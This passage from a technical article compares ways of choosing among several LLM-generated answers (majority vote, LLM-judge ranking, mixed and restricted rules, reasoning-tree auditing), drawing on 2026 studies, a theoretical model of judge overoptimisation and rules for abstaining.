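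| Candidates | First-ranked selection minus vote, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +13.52 | 12.75 to 14.27 |
| 14 | +0.75 | −0.05 to 1.55 |
| 16 | −0.34 | −1.15 to 0.44 |

The interval stayed above zero up to 12 candidates.

The judge's 13.52-point lead over voting with two candidates makes the judge look better than it is, because a vote between two candidates is right only as often, on average, as picking one at random. If the two agree, there is nothing to choose, and if they disagree, the vote is tied and the program picks one at random.

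Ji and colleagues checked whether the way the program broke ties explained the vote's weakness in small pools, and found that it didn't. Odd-sized pools have fewer ties, but the vote's accuracy in them was within 0.39 points of the average for the neighbouring even sizes. Sharing the credit between tied answers changed accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A vote needs several candidates before agreement between them carries much information.

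The judge was most useful when the pool held very few correct candidates. In pools of six where fewer than a quarter were correct, meaning exactly one, first-ranked selection beat the vote by 40.1 points. A vote can pick the one correct answer only if all six answers differ and the correct one wins the tie. The judge must therefore have ranked it first at least 40 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. In pools where at least a quarter of the candidates were correct, the vote won by 4.0 points with six candidates and 8.2 with 16.

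The published comparison across pool sizes covers only the vote and first-ranked selection. A mixed rule might still beat both with 16 answers, since it did with eight, but its exponent would have to be chosen again for the larger pool.

### What judging costs

Ji and colleagues also estimated the cost of judging for every 1,000 correct answers it adds over a vote on the same candidates. It was 10 cents with two candidates, at most 39 cents with up to six, and $6.28 with 14. With 16, the judge added no correct answers, so the figure is undefined. The cost rose mostly because the gain shrank. Between two and 14 candidates, the implied cost of judging one question rose by a factor of about 3.5, while the gain per question fell by a factor of 18.

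These estimates are probably much too low. The researchers counted tokens from the stored text, and they appear to have counted only the final ranking in the judge's reply. The judge had reasoning switched on, and providers usually charge for reasoning as output. With two candidates, the estimate is $0.0000135 per question, which would buy fewer than 50 output tokens at the listed price even if the prompt were free. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 1,000 additional correct answers would cost about $2 with two candidates and over $40 with 14.

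The figures also leave out the cost of generating the candidates, since both rules use the same ones. Anyone deciding whether to have a judge rank six candidates or take a vote among 14 has to add the cost of eight more responses to the vote. Those responses can easily cost more than one ranking.

In the same study, forcing five agents through six rounds of discussion used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer and did not consistently improve accuracy.

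The generator's settings can matter more than the selection rule. Mimo v2.5 answered 11,241 questions once with its optional reasoning off and once with it on, and DeepSeek ranked 16 candidates per question from each set.

| Mimo's reasoning | Majority vote | First-ranked selection | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.28% | 57.73% | +37.44 |
| On | 61.83% | 64.79% | +2.96 |

The judge, DeepSeek, raised accuracy by 37 points to 57.73 percent on candidates written without reasoning, but a plain vote over candidates written with reasoning scored about four points higher. Some of the gain may come from DeepSeek solving the questions itself, so its accuracy without any candidates would be a useful comparison.

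### A prompt that may have weakened the vote

The low score of 20.28 percent may be partly due to the rotating answer option that Ji and colleagues suggested in their prompts. If the model often argued for the suggested option, though it was free to choose another, its answers would have spread across the options.

That could help or hurt the vote. Wrong answers are easier to outvote when they are scattered than when they all agree, so the rotation might help on a question with a common misconception. But on a question that the model would normally get right six times out of eight, every candidate that defends its suggested option can take a vote away from the correct answer. If the model always followed the suggestion, eight candidates on an eight-option question would give each option one vote, and the winner would be picked at random. A judge might still find the correct candidate, because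 an argument for an arbitrary option is often visibly forced.

Some evidence suggests that the effect was large. If the model mostly answers as it would to a plain question, a vote over 16 answers should do much better than 20 percent, even with as many as ten options. DeepSeek's average candidate in the replay was right 42.53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than its single answers in the medical experiment described earlier (39.88 percent). One would expect a wider gap, because three-quarters of the replay questions came from the broader MMLU-Pro. The two experiments also used different temperatures and prompts, so this comparison doesn't prove much.

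The rotation might also explain why the judge's rank AUC hardly varied with availability for candidates written without reasoning. If availability mostly reflects how often the rotation landed on the right option, it is a poor measure of how hard the question is.

Without any new model calls, the researchers could count how often each candidate chose the option its prompt suggested. To settle the matter, they would need a second set of candidates for the same questions, written by the same model with the same number of attempts but without the suggestion. The same judge would rank these candidates, and the researchers would run the vote, first-ranked selection and the mixed rule on both sets. If the judge's lead over the vote is much smaller with the plain prompt, then the rotation created part of that lead. If a simple vote with the plain prompt scores above 71 percent, then the rotating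 prompt and the judge together do worse while using more model calls.

### When overruling the vote pays

A judge with full authority changes the result only on questions where its choice differs from the vote's. The change in accuracy is

gain = D × (J − V)

where D is the share of questions on which they differ, and J and V are the accuracies of the judge's choice and the vote's choice on those questions. How often the judge is right elsewhere makes no difference.

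A judge with some ability can still do worse than a majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and then debated for two rounds. The models ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. GPT-4o read the debates and overruled the majority 164 times. It was right to do so 70 times and wrong 94 times, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 points.

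He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That may be part of the explanation, but the dissenters GPT-4o backed were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent of all dissenters, so its judgments carried some useful information. By the researchers' count, though, 43 percent is too low, because an overruling has to be right more than half the time to help on balance.

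The count may make GPT-4o look worse than it is. It seems to score the majority as right whenever the dissenter is wrong, since always siding with the dissenter gives 175 right and 511 wrong, together all 686 splits. With more than two options, both sides can be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy.

### Limiting what the judge may overrule

He and colleagues replaced the judge's verdict with a small classifier made of decision trees and trained on labelled debates. Its 22 inputs include how often each model changed its position, which side the others supported, and scores that GPT-4o gave to the reasoning. The program picks the dissenter's answer only if the classifier's estimated probability that the dissenter is right exceeds a threshold. This produced 39 correct overrulings and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 points. The classifier found fewer correct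 dissenters than GPT-4o did, but it made about a tenth as many mistakes.

The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored, and one benchmark had only 33 splits. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen after the fact, the gain was 1.08 points. Much of the classifier's information came from the debates, so a system that samples independent answers would need other inputs, such as the size of the majority and the ranks of the candidates outside it.

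A restricted rule can also require evidence. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) used pools of four candidate answers, all from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off. The questions came from GSM8K and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

On HotpotQA, the restricted rule starts from the majority answer. It switches to the judge's choice only if the judge's choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears, the program can report a third answer that the model works out from scratch, if that answer does.

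| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate in the pool | 55.4% | 15.33% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.33% | 20.0% |
| Judge with full authority | 56.8% | 15.67% | 10.0% |
| Restricted rule | 58.2% | 17.33% | 26.7% |

Giving the judge full authority improved on the vote by 1.0 point on GSM8K, or five questions, and by one question on the larger HotpotQA set. On 30 further questions, which Zhang and colleagues held out until they had settled on the rule, the judge got three right and the vote got six. A difference of three questions is too small to show that the judge does active harm, though they present it that way.

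The restricted rule beat the vote by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on the larger HotpotQA set, with 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero. On the 30 further questions, the rule kept the majority answer 22 times, took the judge's choice four times and took a fresh answer four times. None of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to limiting what the same judge may overrule. That can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where their rule doesn't use the judge's preference. It reports an answer that the model derives and checks in an additional call, and falls back on the vote if the program can't parse that answer. The GSM8K result therefore supports giving the model another checked attempt at the problem, which is useful but different from restricting the judge. The new answers on HotpotQA also came from an additional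 call, so restricting the judge explains only part of the gain there.

The word-for-word test can't settle the question about February 1900, because a page about the calendar is likely to contain both "28 days" and "29 days". The test also rejects a correct answer that uses different words from the document.

The small gain from full authority is still a reason not to expect the seven points that Ji and colleagues found for the mixed rule. The gain was smaller partly because the candidates of Zhang and colleagues mostly agreed. All four gave the same answer on 352 of the 500 GSM8K questions, so a rule that only selects among them could make a difference on just 148. The judge was also small and didn't reason first. Ji and colleagues used a stronger judge and a prompt that encouraged disagreement, which gave the judge far more chances to improve on the vote.

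Another approach narrows what the judge reads. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, in which a program splits the rationales into steps and merges steps with the same meaning. This produces a tree that branches wherever the rationales diverge. Two rationales for February 1900 might share the step "4 divides 1900", after which one concludes that 1900 was a leap year and the other checks whether 400 divides it. At each branch, the judge sees the shared steps and the next few on each side, then chooses a side. If the judge can't settle on an answer at the end, the system uses the one with the most support.

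Yang and colleagues tried this on the output of four multi-agent systems built from small models. Averaged over four benchmarks, an ordinary judge did slightly worse than majority vote in three systems and 0.1 points better in the fourth. AgentAuditor beat majority vote by 2.7 to 3.6 points. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor recovered the correct answer in 65 percent of cases on GSM8K and 82 percent on a set of competition maths problems.

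The tree may account for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained the judge on labelled examples in which the more popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it could not rely on popularity alone. When the surviving branches disagree, the judge may also solve the problem itself and pick the branch that matches its answer. Testing the trained judge on whole rationales would show how much the tree adds.

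### Why more samples can make selection worse

First-ranked selection can get worse as the pool grows, even if the judge is usually right. Imagine a generator that writes a correct response 30 percent of the time, an ordinary wrong one 68 percent of the time and, 2 percent of the time, a wrong one so persuasive that the judge ranks it above everything else. The judge always ranks correct responses above ordinary wrong ones. First-ranked selection then succeeds if the pool has at least one correct response and no persuasive wrong one:

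P(success) = 0.98^k − 0.68^k

| Responses sampled (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 71% | 81% | 72% | 45% |

Sampling up to eight responses mostly adds correct answers to pools that had none, but sampling more than eight mostly adds wrong responses that the judge mistakes for correct ones. A mixed rule would be less affected, because in a large pool the persuasive wrong answer usually appears in only one or two responses, while the correct answer appears in many.

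*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) derives the same effect in a model with exact solutions in some limits. The generator's answers are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The right answer is also a number, but the judge scores each answer by how close it is to a separate reference number. A temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the program's choice. At T = 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring answer, and at a very high temperature it picks almost at random.

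Write Δ for the distance from m to the right answer, Δ′ for the distance from m to the judge's number (both with their signs), and τ for T/(2s²). When τ is large, the expected squared error is approximately

error ≈ Δ² + s² − (C₁/τ)(1 − 1/k) + (C₂/τ²)(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)

with C₁ = 2ΔΔ′ + s² and C₂ = C₁ + Δ′². The first two terms are the error of a random pick. The C₁ term is the benefit of following the judge, and most of it arrives within the first few samples. The C₂ term is the harm from following it too closely. It is zero at k = 2 and keeps growing for longer. A judge whose number is far from the generator's typical answer has a large Δ′, which raises C₂ relative to C₁.

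Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives a best number of samples of about

k = (4/3) × τ*/(τ* − τ), where τ* = 3C₂/C₁

If C₂ is ten times C₁, then τ* is 30, and at τ = 25 the best number of samples is 8. At τ = 30 or above, more samples always help, because the program follows the judge too loosely for the judge's errors to build up. If the judge's number is right, the error at T = 0 falls roughly as 1/k², and there is no limit to the useful number of samples.

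For a fixed k, the best temperature is also finite and above zero when the judge is imperfect, and it falls as the judge improves. Similarly, the mixed rule does best at t = 2 to 4, between ignoring the judge and relying on it entirely. The two rules are closely related because both add up the weights of the candidates that give the same answer. Halder and Pehlevan's program then reports an answer with probability equal to its combined weight, while the mixed rule reports the answer with the largest combined weight.

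In slides for the 2026 conference version, Halder and Pehlevan state that, in general, following the judge a little helps when answers with higher scores tend to have smaller errors, but following it closely can backfire when answers with unusually high or low scores have larger errors. Both can be true of the same judge, as in the example with the persuasive 2 percent.

They tested these predictions with Llama-3-8B answering GSM8K questions and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge. They found both a best number of samples and a best temperature. A more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts. With a specialised model that checks each step of a solution, the error fell slowly but almost steadily as the number of samples grew. According to their fitted curves, doubling the samples cut the error rate by about 12 percent for Llama-3-8B and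 4 percent for a small DeepSeek model.

Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement as qualitative, which is fair, since exam answers aren't draws from a normal distribution. The pool-size results of Ji and colleagues don't confirm the theory either. The judge's lead over the vote can shrink because the vote improves, even while first-ranked selection is still getting better. A builder has to plot the chosen rule's accuracy against k on labelled questions to see whether it starts to fall.

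### When to give no answer

A rule that only selects among candidates can't help when all of them are wrong, and the program can't identify such a pool without labels. It can still decline to answer when the candidates seem likely to be wrong. Every question got an answer in the selection experiments above, so they provide no direct evidence of how well declining works.

The threshold depends on how bad an error is. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and no answer scores 0, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 percent when an error loses as much as a right answer gains, and 80 percent when it loses four times as much.

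The chance of being right has to come from labelled questions. One simple method groups them by signs that will also be visible in use, such as the size of the majority and whether the judge's first choice agrees with it. These figures for 400 labelled questions are invented:

| Pool of eight | Questions | Reported answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a majority of five or more | 200 | 92% |
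| Judge agrees with a smaller leading group | 100 | 74% |
| Judge and vote disagree | 100 | 48% |

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains, the program should answer only the first group. Its average score per question is then 0.30, compared with −0.18 if it answers everything. But it leaves half the questions unanswered, including many it would have got right. A group of 100 gives only a rough estimate, so a group close to the threshold needs more labelled questions before the program relies on that estimate.

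This method can't catch a mistake that the generator and judge share, because it puts pools of answers with that mistake in the safest group. For the other groups, it is often worth trying a second model, a source document or a code tool before giving up on a question.

### Which rule to start with

To use the table, the builder needs a labelled sample whose candidate answers come from the system's own generator and are ranked by the system's own judge. If several rows apply, the builder can compare their rules on one part of the sample and measure the performance of the best one on another part.

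| What the labelled sample shows | Rule to start with | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually form the largest group | Majority vote, no judge | Add more until accuracy levels off |
| Correct answers are often present but outnumbered, and the judge does better than the vote where they differ | Mixed rule, with t between 2 and 4 for a pool of eight | About 6 to 12, with t chosen again for each size |
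| The judge ranks well, but the budget allows only two or three answers | First-ranked selection | 2 or 3 |
| The judge finds some outnumbered correct answers but does worse than the vote where they differ | Majority vote, which the judge may overrule only with checkable evidence or above a tested threshold | As for majority vote |
| Code or a source document can check the answer | Run the check first, then choose among the answers that pass | Enough that one usually passes |
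| Accuracy falls as the pool grows | Smaller pool, or a lower t | The number at which accuracy peaked |
| The judge's first choice is no better than a random candidate | Majority vote, no judge | As for majority vote |
| Most pools contain no correct answer | Abstain, and improve the generator or give it sources | More samples only if they add correct answers |
| The estimated chance of being right is below c/(1 + c) | Abstain, or pass the question to a person | One further batch first, if the sample shows that it helps |
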